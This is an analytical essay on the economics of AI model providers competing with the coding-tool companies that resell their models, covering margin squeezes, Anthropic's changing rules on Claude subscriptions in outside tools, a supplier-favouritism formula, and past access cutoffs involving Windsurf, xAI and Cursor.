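
### The margin squeeze

Suppose a model provider sells its own coding tool for $200 a month. Each month, a typical user consumes tokens worth $120 at API prices, and a heavy user consumes $600 worth. A rival that buys the same tokens through the API and also charges $200 keeps $80 from each typical user and loses $400 on each heavy one, so its overall earnings depend on the ratio of typical to heavy users.

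| Heavy users | Average token cost per user | Left from $200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $80 |
| 10% | $168 | $32 |
| 20% | $216 | −$16 |
| 30% | $264 | −$64 |

If the rival also spends $30 a month per user on staff, servers and support, it breaks even when about 10% of its users are heavy. But it can't assume it will get an average mix of users. If it caps use at $200 of tokens, heavy users will leave for the provider's plan. If only the provider's plan has a cap, heavy users will come to the rival, and each one will cancel out what eight typical users contribute after other costs.

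The provider doesn't face this problem because it pays the cost of computing, not the API price. If running the model costs a fifth of the API price, a heavy user costs the provider $120 and still leaves it $80.

The test for a margin squeeze is whether the provider's own product team could make a profit if it had to buy tokens at the API price. If 20% of users were heavy users, the team would lose $16 per user before any other costs, so an equally efficient rival could not survive at that price. If 5% were, the average token cost would be $144, leaving $56 to cover $30 of other costs. A rival that still lost money would be less efficient than the provider. Whether a squeeze in this economic sense is illegal depends on the country.

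Applying the test to Claude Code requires knowing how much computing subscribers use on a $200 plan. The best-known figures come from a Forbes article of 5 March 2026, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. An internal analysis at Cursor found that a $200 subscriber could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025. A separate source, who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending patterns, told Forbes that the figure had since risen to about $5,000.

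AI Productivity's *The Real Cost of Claude Code* objected that the $5,000 figure was based on retail prices. It calculated that a user would need 150 to 200 million tokens a day, 95% of them read from the cache, to reach that figure at the list prices for Claude Opus 4.6. This is roughly right, since that much use costs about $3,300 to $4,400 over 30 days, before any output, at $5 per million tokens for input and $0.50 per million for cache reads. AI Fire's *Claude Code does not cost Anthropic $5,000 per user* estimated Anthropic's real cost at closer to $500, though neither site had access to Anthropic's accounts.

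The objection is relevant to whether Anthropic loses money on these subscribers, but a rival still has to pay close to the retail price. If the figures are right, a rival without a large discount would spend up to $5,000 on a customer who could get the same use from Anthropic for $200. But $5,000 is a maximum, and the test depends on the whole mix of users, which only Anthropic knows.

The commentator Ding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, estimated that developers paid about a fifth as much per token through Claude Code as Cursor paid through the API. Ding argued that Anthropic kept its own margin near zero to drive resellers out. Ding cites no documents showing this intent, and a company that wanted to win subscribers quickly might have set the same price. Anthropic also stood to lose a lot of revenue if resellers left. In August 2025, VentureBeat reported that Cursor and GitHub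 Copilot together accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in run-rate revenue.

Estimates of Cursor's own gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, all come from outsiders or unnamed sources:

- Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* cites the investment firm Foundamental for a margin of minus 30% in mid-2025, with $650 million going to Anthropic against $500 million in annual revenue. It says Cursor reached a slight profit after launching its own model that November.
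- Ding gives minus 23% as a recent figure in spring 2026, and says the margin was slightly positive for at least the first year of reselling.
- According to The Decoder, Forbes reported in March 2026 that Cursor lost money on consumer subscriptions but made a profit on business plans.

The first two disagree about whether Cursor was still losing money in early 2026. Forbes' split between consumers and businesses is more useful to another product company because it fits the arithmetic above. Individuals on a flat plan can use far more than they pay for, while businesses pay for extra use.

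### Claude subscriptions inside outside tools

If a $200 subscription buys thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, users will want to use them in whatever tool they prefer. Many did so in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, by signing in with their Claude accounts. OpenCode then sent requests as if they came from Claude Code. According to AI Productivity, the same work would have cost more than $1,000 a month through the API. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began blocking subscription logins outside its own apps.

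The rules then changed several times in ten months:

- **February:** Anthropic's documentation banned the use of these logins "in any other product, tool, or service". After an outcry from developers, Anthropic said that nothing was actually changing, as Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* recounted.
- **April:** Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that browses the web, answers messages and runs code for its user. The Decoder (2026) gave the start date as 5 April. Users had to buy extra usage or switch to an API key, though Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) offered them a one-time credit that also worked in outside products.
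- **May:** Anthropic announced that it would support outside agents again, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI used the moment to invite unhappy users to Codex.
- **June:** On 15 June, the day the new credit was due to start, Anthropic paused the plan. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that use through third-party apps still counts against the ordinary subscription limits.
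- **October:** Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Max subscribers get $100 and Ultra subscribers $200.

Anthropic's main stated reason was capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web (2026) reported that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of tokens at API prices, far more than a person typing questions into a chat window could use. Anthropic has also cited abuse of its systems and the difficulty of supporting users whose problems arise in software it doesn't control.

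The capacity argument is strong for an agent that runs all night but weaker for a tool like Zed, where a developer sits at the keyboard and runs Claude Code inside another editor. Zed told its users that under the May plan, such use would no longer count against their subscription limits. It would instead draw on a new credit of $20 for Pro subscribers and $100 or $200 for the two Max plans, and users would pay API rates once the credit ran out. The same work in Anthropic's own terminal program would have stayed within the flat plan. If a $200 plan really allowed up to $5,000 of use, the $200 credit was worth 4% of that maximum. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* also noted that heavy users of outside tools would pay more than before.

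Tool makers could therefore fairly complain that the price depended on whose product the developer was using. They also had to explain to customers a policy that Anthropic kept revising. But they were asking Anthropic to let competing products use a discount designed to sell Anthropic's own, and few suppliers would willingly agree to that.

Anthropic's current rules treat a tool's developer differently from its users. *Legal and compliance* bars outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or sending requests through a customer's Pro, Max or Ultra account. A company may still run Claude Code inside its product if it leaves the program unmodified and each user signs in and pays Anthropic directly. Anthropic says it may enforce these rules without notice. The rules remain somewhat unclear for tools that users connect to Claude themselves, because the support page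 says subscriptions cover third-party apps. A company that depends on such a connection should ask Anthropic for written approval.

### What a product company can do

Caching should come first because customers lose nothing by it. Without a cache, the example request on Sonnet 5.5 would cost $0.12 instead of $0.044. The harness should keep its instructions identical at the start of every prompt, since the provider can only reuse unchanged text. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache at twice the input price. On Opus 5.5, storing 50,000 tokens costs $0.25 for five minutes or $0.40 for an hour, so the longer cache saves money if the developer is likely to take even one break lasting between five minutes and an hour. Work that can wait, such as an overnight code review, costs half as much if the company sends it as a batch.

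Routing saves money when a cheaper model can do the job. Sending 200 of the 300 requests to Sonnet 5.5 and 100 to Opus 5.5 reduces the monthly cost from $26.40 to $17.60, which brings it back under the price of a $20 subscription. But the router should choose a model at the start of a task. If it moves a conversation with 50,000 input tokens to Opus halfway through, Opus has to process all of it from scratch, and that one request costs $0.29 instead of $0.088.

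Customers may also suspect that a router serves the seller's interests. When Cursor's router is on its Cost setting, a request uses up the customer's allowance at the rate for Cursor's own models, whichever model answers, so Cursor gains by choosing a cheap one. On the Balance and Intelligence settings, which only teams and enterprises can use, Cursor charges list price for outside models, so the customer gets the saving from a cheaper model.

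**Caps** limit the loss on any one subscriber. A company with a $20 plan and $4 of other costs per user could include $14 of tokens at list price and still keep $2 if the subscriber used the whole allowance. The $14 buys about 318 of the example requests on Sonnet 5.5 or 159 on Opus 5.5. Stating the allowance in dollars and showing a running total in the product would avoid much of the anger that Cursor faced in 2025.

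Under **pass-through pricing**, a company charges customers the supplier's price, with or without a markup. The form of the markup affects which models the company wants its customers to use. Cursor's team fee of $0.25 per million tokens adds $0.013 to the example request on either model, which is 30% of the price on Sonnet 5.5 and 8% on Fable 5.2. A 10% markup like Zed's would earn about four times as much on Fable as on Sonnet, so the company would gain by steering customers to the more expensive model.

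Pass-through pricing protects the company from losses on heavy users, but it also lets them see how much they could save elsewhere. The heavy user from the earlier example would pay $660 with a 10% markup, compared with $200 for the provider's flat plan. Even if better caching and routing halved the $660 bill, it would still be $330. A company that buys all its tokens at API prices can't win that customer on price. It would do better to let such users run Claude Code inside its product under their own subscriptions, and to earn its margin from teams that pay by usage and value administration, security controls and a choice of models.

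## Judging whether a supplier will become a rival

A model provider that launches a finished product can earn more from each user, but it risks losing API revenue from the companies it now competes with. Whether it loses that revenue depends largely on how easily those companies can switch to another provider.

A coding company with 50,000 users might earn its model provider a monthly profit of $10 per user, or $500,000 in total. The provider could earn $15 per user from its own tool. If it won over 20,000 of the users, it would gain $300,000 and lose the $200,000 it used to earn on them through the API, leaving it $100,000 better off each month. But it would still earn $300,000 a month from the coding company's other 30,000 users. If the company moved more than a third of their requests to another provider, the first provider would make less than it did before it launched the tool.

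Usage data can change whether launching a rival tool is worthwhile, because a provider learns more from people who use its own tool. If the data were worth $5 per user a month, the provider would be $200,000 better off before the coding company reacted. The coding company would then have to move two-thirds of its remaining requests away from the provider for the launch to leave the provider worse off.

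### When it pays to give rivals worse service

Besanson turned this trade-off into a formula. One supplier sells API access to several rivals and competes with them for the same customers. It chooses how good a service each product gets, which includes speed, reliability, features and the amount of text a request may contain. The supplier favours its own product when

```
a × m × S × [(1 − S) + s]  >  p × r × e / q
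```

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share of a product's quality that comes from the model service | 0.6 |
| m | Supplier's margin on each customer of its own product | 1 |
| S | Market share of the supplier's own product | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| p | Price a rival pays for API access | 0.2 |
| r | Probability that a rival enters the market using this supplier | 0.8 |
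| e | Percentage change in r when service quality changes by 1% | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of the service a rival gets, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |

The letter e meant a company's own effort in Besanson's equation for product quality. Here it measures how readily rivals leave.

The left side is what the supplier gains from a small gap in service, and the right side is the API revenue it loses because some rivals leave:

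```
gain = 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.144
loss = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8       = 0.100
```

The gain is larger, so this supplier would favour its own product. Making that product better accounts for 0.126 of the 0.144 gain, and the remaining 0.018 comes from customers who leave a rival because its service got worse. A product company that watches only for a slower API could therefore miss the more likely change, in which the supplier's own tool gets something that API customers can't buy.

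If rivals can switch more easily and e doubles to 1, the loss rises to 0.200. That is more than the gain, so the supplier no longer wants a gap. In the full model, q would change too, because a supplier that fears losing customers serves them better. But q can't exceed 1, and even at 1 the loss would be 0.160, so the result still reverses if the other numbers stay the same.

Besanson defines e broadly to include rivals that close down, move to another provider or reroute only part of their traffic. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, is a recent example from outside coding. Spellbook switched a large part of its model purchases to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which also reviews contracts, according to a Forbes article that Sacra's *Anthropic* cites.

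The formula has several weaknesses:

- **It has only one supplier.** Competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google enters only through e.
- **Nobody has estimated it from data.** Even the value of a for coding, between 0.7 and 0.8, is Besanson's judgement.
- **The example depends on the margin.** Besanson's own pricing equation implies a margin of about 1.43 for a supplier with a 30% share. The gain would then be 0.206, and doubling e would not quite reverse the result.
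- **The paper contains errors.** The derivation in its appendix confirms the formula, but the explanation in the main text multiplies S by itself where it should multiply S by s. In the example, that would triple the gain from customers who leave a weakened rival.

The gap that Besanson reports for Google is also larger than the paper's own formula allows. The formula subtracts the loss from the gain and divides the result by a cost parameter, which the paper sets to 1. Using 0.8 for a, 0.4 for m and 20 rivals, the paper gives Google a gap of 0.27. With those inputs, the formula can't produce more than about 0.08, whatever Google's market share. The formula is useful for finding which changes make a supplier more dangerous, but its scores for particular companies are not reliable.

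### Anthropic and Cursor, 2023 to spring 2026

Cursor released its editor in 2023, initially with OpenAI's models. During 2024, Claude became one of the main reasons to use it. Anthropic had no coding product then, so S was zero, as was the gain from favouring its own product, and Anthropic had good reason to supply Cursor well. The relationship was close enough that Cursor credited multi-year partnerships with model providers, including Anthropic, when it launched its $200 plan in 2025 (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*).

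Anthropic reportedly assured Cursor that Claude Code was a research effort. This may have been sincere, since Anthropic first released the tool as a limited research preview in February 2025. It made the tool generally available in May, which explains why Sacra and Besanson give different launch dates. But Anthropic could not have known how well the tool would sell, and such an assurance would not have stopped it from investing more once customers wanted it.

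In July 2025, Cursor hired Boris Cherny, who led engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, and Cat Wu, its product manager. The Information reported that both returned to Anthropic about two weeks later. By then Cursor was competing with Anthropic for staff as well as subscribers, but Anthropic kept selling it Claude.

Claude Code's run-rate revenue passed $500 million in August 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026, a figure Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also gives. The February figure was about twice the $1.2 billion that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together were reportedly paying Anthropic in summer 2025. Both customers may have spent more by February, but Anthropic no longer needed them to reach programmers.

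The formula shows how much a successful launch can change a supplier's incentives. In the table, only the market share of the supplier's own product varies, and all other numbers are the same as in the example.

| Share of the supplier's own product | Gain from favouring it | Loss of API revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 18% | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 30% | 0.144 | 0.100 |
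| 54% | 0.181 | 0.100 |

The last row uses Claude Code's share of the market for AI programming tools in early 2026, as Besanson cites it from industry reports. The other inputs aren't measurements of Anthropic, so the table can't show that Anthropic crossed the threshold. But it shows why a supplier can be a good partner for two years and have different interests in the third, even if its character and management stay the same.

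Besanson rated the risk in Anthropic's coding business as "elevated" in April 2026 but found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than outside tools. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson noted that a temporary capacity shortage or a change in users' requests could produce the same complaints.

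Those complaints attracted attention partly because they fit another of Besanson's results. In a two-period version of the model, the supplier treats everyone equally at first so that rivals will build on its API. Once switching has become expensive, it worsens their service as far as it can without making it worthwhile for them to leave. Cursor had some protection because its users could already choose models from several providers.

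A product company can check for unequal service with a test that Besanson sketches for outside auditors. The company sends identical tasks through the supplier's own tool and through the API at the same time, then compares response times, errors and limits. It has to repeat this for months to rule out temporary shortages. Even a lasting difference wouldn't prove favouritism, because a tool like Claude Code has its own instructions and caching, which can legitimately make it faster.

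The formula leaves out the larger threat to Cursor, which was that a supplier would undercut its prices. Besanson built the formula to study suppliers that worsen their service, but a supplier can take a product company's customers even while its API works perfectly well. The customers whose renewals made the news objected to Cursor's price, not to how well Claude ran inside it.

By spring 2026 the rivalry was mutual, because Cursor stood to gain a great deal by replacing Anthropic, one of its suppliers. SpaceX had acquired an option to buy Cursor, and PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor 60 Billion More Reasons to Question the AI Thesis* (2026) judged that the purchase depended on whether Cursor could use SpaceX's chips to train a model that rivalled Claude Code and Codex. If the model disappointed, PitchBook expected SpaceX to abandon the purchase and pay Cursor $10 billion.

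### How much the product company depends on its supplier

A product company can use its logs to measure how much it depends on a supplier, but it should choose the measure carefully. The choice matters, for example, when a company uses an expensive model for long agent tasks and a cheap one from another provider for everything else.

| Measure | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30% | 70% |
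| Tokens | 60% | 40% |
| Spending on models | 85% | 15% |

Measured by number of requests, the company seems to rely mostly on the cheap model. But customers may well subscribe for the long tasks, which the expensive model handles, in which case that model's provider could do the company far more damage.

None of these measures shows how many customers would leave if a model became unavailable. One way to find out is to switch a small, random group of users to the second-best model for two weeks and see whether they finish fewer tasks or cancel more often. The test works best when the product normally chooses the model, because users who picked Claude by name will object to a substitute even if it does the job equally well, and they can get Claude directly from Anthropic.

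### How much the supplier depends on the product company

A model provider's dependence on the products built on its models is harder to measure, because providers don't normally name their customers. Published figures for the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from coding products range from a fifth to nearly a half. Readers can check these figures against Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added results up to September a week later.

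Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the draft showed two unnamed customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. 程 puts each customer's share at 12%, or about $550 million. Sacra found in the filing that no customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together made up about 25%.

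| Published claim | Comparison with the filing |
|---|---|
| Cursor and GitHub Copilot: $1.2 billion of $4 billion in run-rate revenue, mid-2025 | Plausible, if they were the two unnamed customers |
| Cursor alone: nearly half | Impossible for 2025 as a whole |
| SpaceX and Microsoft: about a fifth, October 2026 | Possible only if each was just under 10% |

The first claim works out at 30%, compared with 24% in the filing, but the figures cover different periods. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August, according to Anthropic (2025), and Sacra puts it at $9 billion by the end of the year. Two customers could easily account for 30% of revenue in a summer month and 24% over the year if other customers' spending grew faster. The two customers' identities are still a guess. 程 traces the names to investors cited by The Information,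 which had not confirmed them.

The second claim may have started as a share of API revenue. If $2.7 billion of the $4 billion came through the API, $1.2 billion would be 44% of API revenue. Someone could have turned "nearly half of API revenue from two customers" into "nearly half of revenue from Cursor". No customer in the filing accounts for close to half of revenue.

The October claim is harder to verify. Two customers just under 10% each would leave only about 5% for the other three in the top five, and even less in the third quarter, when Sacra's figures put the top five at 21%. The claim fits the first half of the year better, when the top five's share works out at roughly 29%. The claim must also count what Cursor spent before SpaceX bought it in August. Microsoft uses Claude in its office software as well as in GitHub Copilot, so even an accurate figure would overstate how much Anthropic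 depends on coding tools.

Two accounting details affect all these shares. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Yet no customer exceeds 10% of revenue, so Anthropic evidently counts the companies that use Claude as its customers, not the three cloud companies that resell it. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic also counts the full price of marketplace sales as revenue, including the part the cloud companies keep. If marketplace sales were half of revenue and the cloud companies kept 20% of them, Anthropic would keep $90 of every $100 in revenue. A direct customer with a 12% share of revenue would then provide over 13% of what Anthropic kept.

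For a product company, the trend in its share of a supplier's revenue matters more than the exact share. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A customer that paid $550 million in 2025, about 12% of Anthropic's revenue, could have paid six times as much in those nine months and still have accounted for less than 10%. That customer would have lost bargaining power despite spending much more.

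### What losing a customer costs the supplier

How much losing a customer would hurt a model provider depends on the provider's fixed costs as well as the customer's share of revenue. Anthropic has promised its own suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. A provider in that position has good reason to keep large API customers.

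But this holds only if the provider has computing power to spare. Anthropic wrote in its filing that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). When chips are scarce, a provider that loses one customer can sell that capacity to another or use it for its own product. A product company is therefore in a weaker position during a shortage than its spending suggests.

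According to Kahn, Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to multiyear contracts that they can't cancel, with a minimum spend and cheaper tokens. A product company that signs one gives up much of its ability to leave. In the formula, worse service is expensive for the supplier because customers can leave, so the company should ask for promises about service in return, such as a guaranteed number of tokens per minute and new models on the day they become generally available.

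Cursor has had an unusual form of protection since August, because its new owner, SpaceX, sells computing power to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, reported that Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach $3.1 billion a month, according to Fried. Anthropic's five largest customers together paid it about $1.2 billion a month in the third quarter, so whatever SpaceX spends on Claude for Cursor is small by comparison.

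Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, starting in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found two agreements in the filing. One allows notice from January 2027 and the other from March, so the earliest exits would be in April and May. Until then, each company can seriously harm the other, which gives both a reason to keep Claude available in Cursor. That reason will weaken if Anthropic builds up enough capacity elsewhere.

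### GitHub Copilot as a customer of several rivals

GitHub Copilot was first built on OpenAI's models. In 2024 GitHub added Claude and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet available to all Copilot users, according to 程. Users and their employers can now choose among Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the same product.

This makes e high in Besanson's formula. If Anthropic gave Copilot slower service, developers could switch to a GPT model from the same menu within seconds, and Anthropic would lose revenue to its closest competitor. GitHub wouldn't have to negotiate or rebuild anything first.

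Microsoft made the same change in other products. According to Besanson, it announced Claude for Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents, in September 2025, and added it to more of its office software in March 2026. It also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Besanson had expected a company with Microsoft's reach to steer users towards favoured models, and concluded that competition and regulators' attention had prevented this.

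Copilot's position is hard for a smaller company to copy. Microsoft is Anthropic's investor, customer, cloud provider, distributor and competitor, as Almazora noted. Anthropic also owes Microsoft $31.4 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033. Anthropic warned investors that the incentives created by such relationships "may not be fully aligned" with its own. These ties also make it hard for either company to mistreat the other in one business without putting their other dealings at risk.

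A startup can offer models from several suppliers. This protects it from one supplier's decisions, but not from a strategy that all its suppliers share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell a coding agent, so a coding startup that buys models from all three also competes with all three.

The company also has to stay able to switch suppliers. If it tunes its instructions and tools for Claude and tests GPT only once a year, GPT will perform badly when it is needed. Sending a tenth of ordinary traffic to the second supplier all year lowers quality somewhat but keeps the alternative working. It also shows the first supplier that the company can leave.

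### What happened on Amazon and Android

In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) studied what happens when the owner of a platform enters its partners' markets. They followed products that independent sellers offered on Amazon and found that, over ten months, Amazon started selling about 3% of those products itself. It tended to choose products that were already successful and to avoid those that needed a lot of effort from the seller to grow.

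Amazon's entry helped buyers in some ways, because shipping costs fell and demand rose. But small sellers became less inclined to expand on the platform after Amazon began selling their products. Zhu and Liu's results suggest that a partner is most at risk of competition from the platform's owner when it has proved that people want something the owner can easily supply.

Coding tools fit the first half of that description very well. By early 2025, Cursor had shown that programmers would pay for an agent, and Anthropic already had the most important component. Coding tools fit the second half only in part. A harness that edits files and runs tests was simple enough for Anthropic to build quickly, but administration tools, security reviews and support for large companies take longer. The 3% figure is not a good basis for estimating the odds that Anthropic would compete, because Amazon had an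 enormous number of products to choose from, while coding was among the most valuable uses of Claude.

Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, found that when Google seemed likely to compete with certain Android apps, developers updated those apps less often and raised their prices. The developers shifted their innovation to new apps and to apps that Google was not threatening. Wen and Zhu thought this shift might be beneficial, because many of the threatened apps had similar features and some of the work on them was duplicated.

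Cursor's steep renewal prices in 2026 resemble the first part of that response, though its token bills are a simpler explanation. Its investment in its own models resembles the second. The comparison is limited because an app developer doesn't pay Google for every tap, while a product company pays its supplier for every request. Raising prices therefore helps an app developer's profits more than those of a company whose customers can use the same model elsewhere on a flat-rate plan.

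Entry can also help the companies already in a market. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer and colleagues, 2018) studied Google's launch of its Photos app in 2015. Developers of competing photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release major updates than developers of similar apps in other categories. The researchers attributed this mainly to the extra attention the launch brought to photography apps. Claude Code may have done something similar by getting more programmers to try agents, and Cursor kept growing for at least a year after Claude Code launched.

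### Warning signs

These signs came before an actual change:

- **The supplier releases a competing tool, even as an experiment.** Claude Code went from a research preview to $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue in a year.
- **The supplier's flat plan includes more use than the same money buys through the API.** Large Cursor customers cited a better deal from Claude Code when their contracts came up for renewal.
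- **The supplier's own tool grows faster than its sales to product companies.** Claude Code's revenue passed the reported spending of Cursor and Copilot shortly before the press began to describe it as Cursor's main problem.
- **A competitor of the supplier tries to buy the product company.** This came before Anthropic restricted Windsurf and before OpenAI gave notice to Cursor. It was a false alarm in one case, since Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it.

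These were false alarms, or remain unproven:

- **The two companies hire each other's staff.** Cherny and Wu went to Cursor and came back, and Anthropic kept supplying Claude.
- **The contract bans competing products.** Anthropic has had such a ban for years and has supplied well-known coding tools throughout.
- **Users complain that the model has got worse.** Nobody has shown that Anthropic weakened Opus 4.6 to favour its own products.
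- **The supplier announces a price rise.** Anthropic cancelled the increase it had planned for September 2026.

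## Preparing for a cut in access, and what past cuts did

Model providers cut off customers, or gave notice that they would, at least five times between June 2025 and August 2026. Customers got between zero and 76 days' notice. Windsurf regained direct access to Claude after about six weeks, and Cursor never lost the OpenAI models it already offered. A product company should therefore prepare mainly to work without a supplier for a month or two, though there are too few cases to rule out a permanent loss.

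### Windsurf, June 2025

Shortly after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would withdraw nearly all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet capacity it sold it directly. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf's users already needed their own API keys to use the newer Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that Anthropic had held back its latest model before it withdrew the older ones.

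*Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (The Decoder, 2025) reported two reasons that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. The main one was OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf. Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic wanted to focus on lasting partnerships. The other was a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic hoped to ease with new capacity from Amazon. The shortage explains why Anthropic wanted to drop some customers, but not why it chose Windsurf, which said it had always been willing to pay.

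Windsurf still had some Claude capacity from other companies that ran the models, but not enough for all its users. It removed Claude 3.x for free and trial users unless they entered their own API keys. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 credit per request to 0.75, so 300 credits now covered 400 requests instead of 300.

These measures work together. Suppose a company can serve only 50 of every 100 requests for a model after losing half of its capacity, and free users make 30 of those 100 requests. If the company removes free users, paying users have to move 20 of the remaining 70 requests to the substitute. Otherwise, 50 of the 100 requests have to move, which a 25% discount is unlikely to achieve.

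On 16 July, Windsurf restored direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 for all paying users, but free users still needed their own API keys. By then OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had fallen through and Cognition had become the buyer, so the timing fits Kaplan's main reason for the cut better than it fits the shortage.

### OpenAI and xAI as Anthropic's customers

Anthropic has also cut off other model developers. In August 2025 it revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API because of a dispute over benchmarking (running the same tests on several models to compare them). OpenAI lost a way to measure a competitor, but its users weren't affected because its products run on its own models.

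In January 2026 Anthropic stopped xAI's engineers from using Claude. State of AI reported that Anthropic found them because their requests came through Cursor. An xAI co-founder told staff that Claude had stopped responding. The co-founder expected the team to work more slowly for a time but to develop xAI's own coding models faster.

In the xAI case, Anthropic blocked one of Cursor's customers but continued to supply Cursor. A company that resells a model may therefore have to explain to a paying customer why a model it offers doesn't work for them. Its terms should say that a model provider can refuse particular users, and whether those users get a refund.

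### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

OpenAI gave Cursor notice on 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. The change-of-control clause had a time limit, so OpenAI had to decide quickly or lose its right to cancel. It proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. The two companies had worked together for nearly four years.

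OpenAI said it withdrew its models from Cursor because it distrusted the new owner, SpaceX. It wrote that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and said the terms xAI broke were similar to xAI's own. OpenAI added that it felt more responsible for how customers used Astra, its next model. Techzine's *OpenAI withdraws models from Cursor following acquisition by SpaceX* noted that OpenAI praised Cursor's team and product and attributed the split entirely to the change of owner.

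Distillation was a reasonable worry because, as IDC pointed out, Cursor could generate a large, concentrated supply of OpenAI's answers to coding problems, including debugging and tool use, which would be valuable training data for Grok. Copying would still have been possible through requests made with developers' own keys, which OpenAI would have continued to allow, since those requests also pass through Cursor's servers. But IDC argued that own-key access would help OpenAI trace misuse and enforce its terms, because OpenAI would have a direct contract with each customer.

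OpenAI also stood to gain commercially, though it never gave this as a reason. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex, because developers who wanted OpenAI's best models in a well-made harness would have one fewer place to find them.

The replies came within hours. Musk wrote "I couldn't care less", but Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said the company was talking to OpenAI about a solution, according to *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (Shah and Kalia). Truell also complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" (Gear Live, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had cited a shortage of computing power when it cut off Windsurf, but by August 2026 it was buying capacity from SpaceX, Cursor's new owner.

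Truell said roughly 5% of Cursor's traffic went to OpenAI's models. That figure doesn't show how the rest was split among the other models Cursor offered, which included Claude, Gemini, Grok and its own Composer models. State of AI called Claude the most heavily used model family in Cursor but gave no source.

Losing a model that handles a small share of traffic can also hurt some customers badly. Forkast objected that calling 5% trivial ignored the work of changing established routines. If every developer sent 5% of their requests to a GPT model, hardly anyone would cancel over its loss, but if 5% of developers used nothing else, Cursor would risk losing those customers. A company in this position should count the users who send most of their requests to the threatened model.

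Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, thought the threat to stop supplying Cursor gave OpenAI less leverage than it seemed to. Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had already released Grok 4.5 together in July, and Cursor offered it on every plan. IDC thought the loss would be more serious, because Cursor would depend more on Anthropic and SpaceX would have to improve Grok quickly.

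OpenAI withheld new models from Cursor starting on the day of the notice, but Cursor kept its access to existing ones throughout. OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived, and the two companies announced an agreement 20 days later, on 2 December.

| Subject | What the companies announced | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's GPT-6 family stays in Cursor, including Astra | Whether Cursor will get every future model on its release day |
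| Use of outputs | Stronger protections for OpenAI's models and what they produce | What the protections are and how OpenAI will check them |
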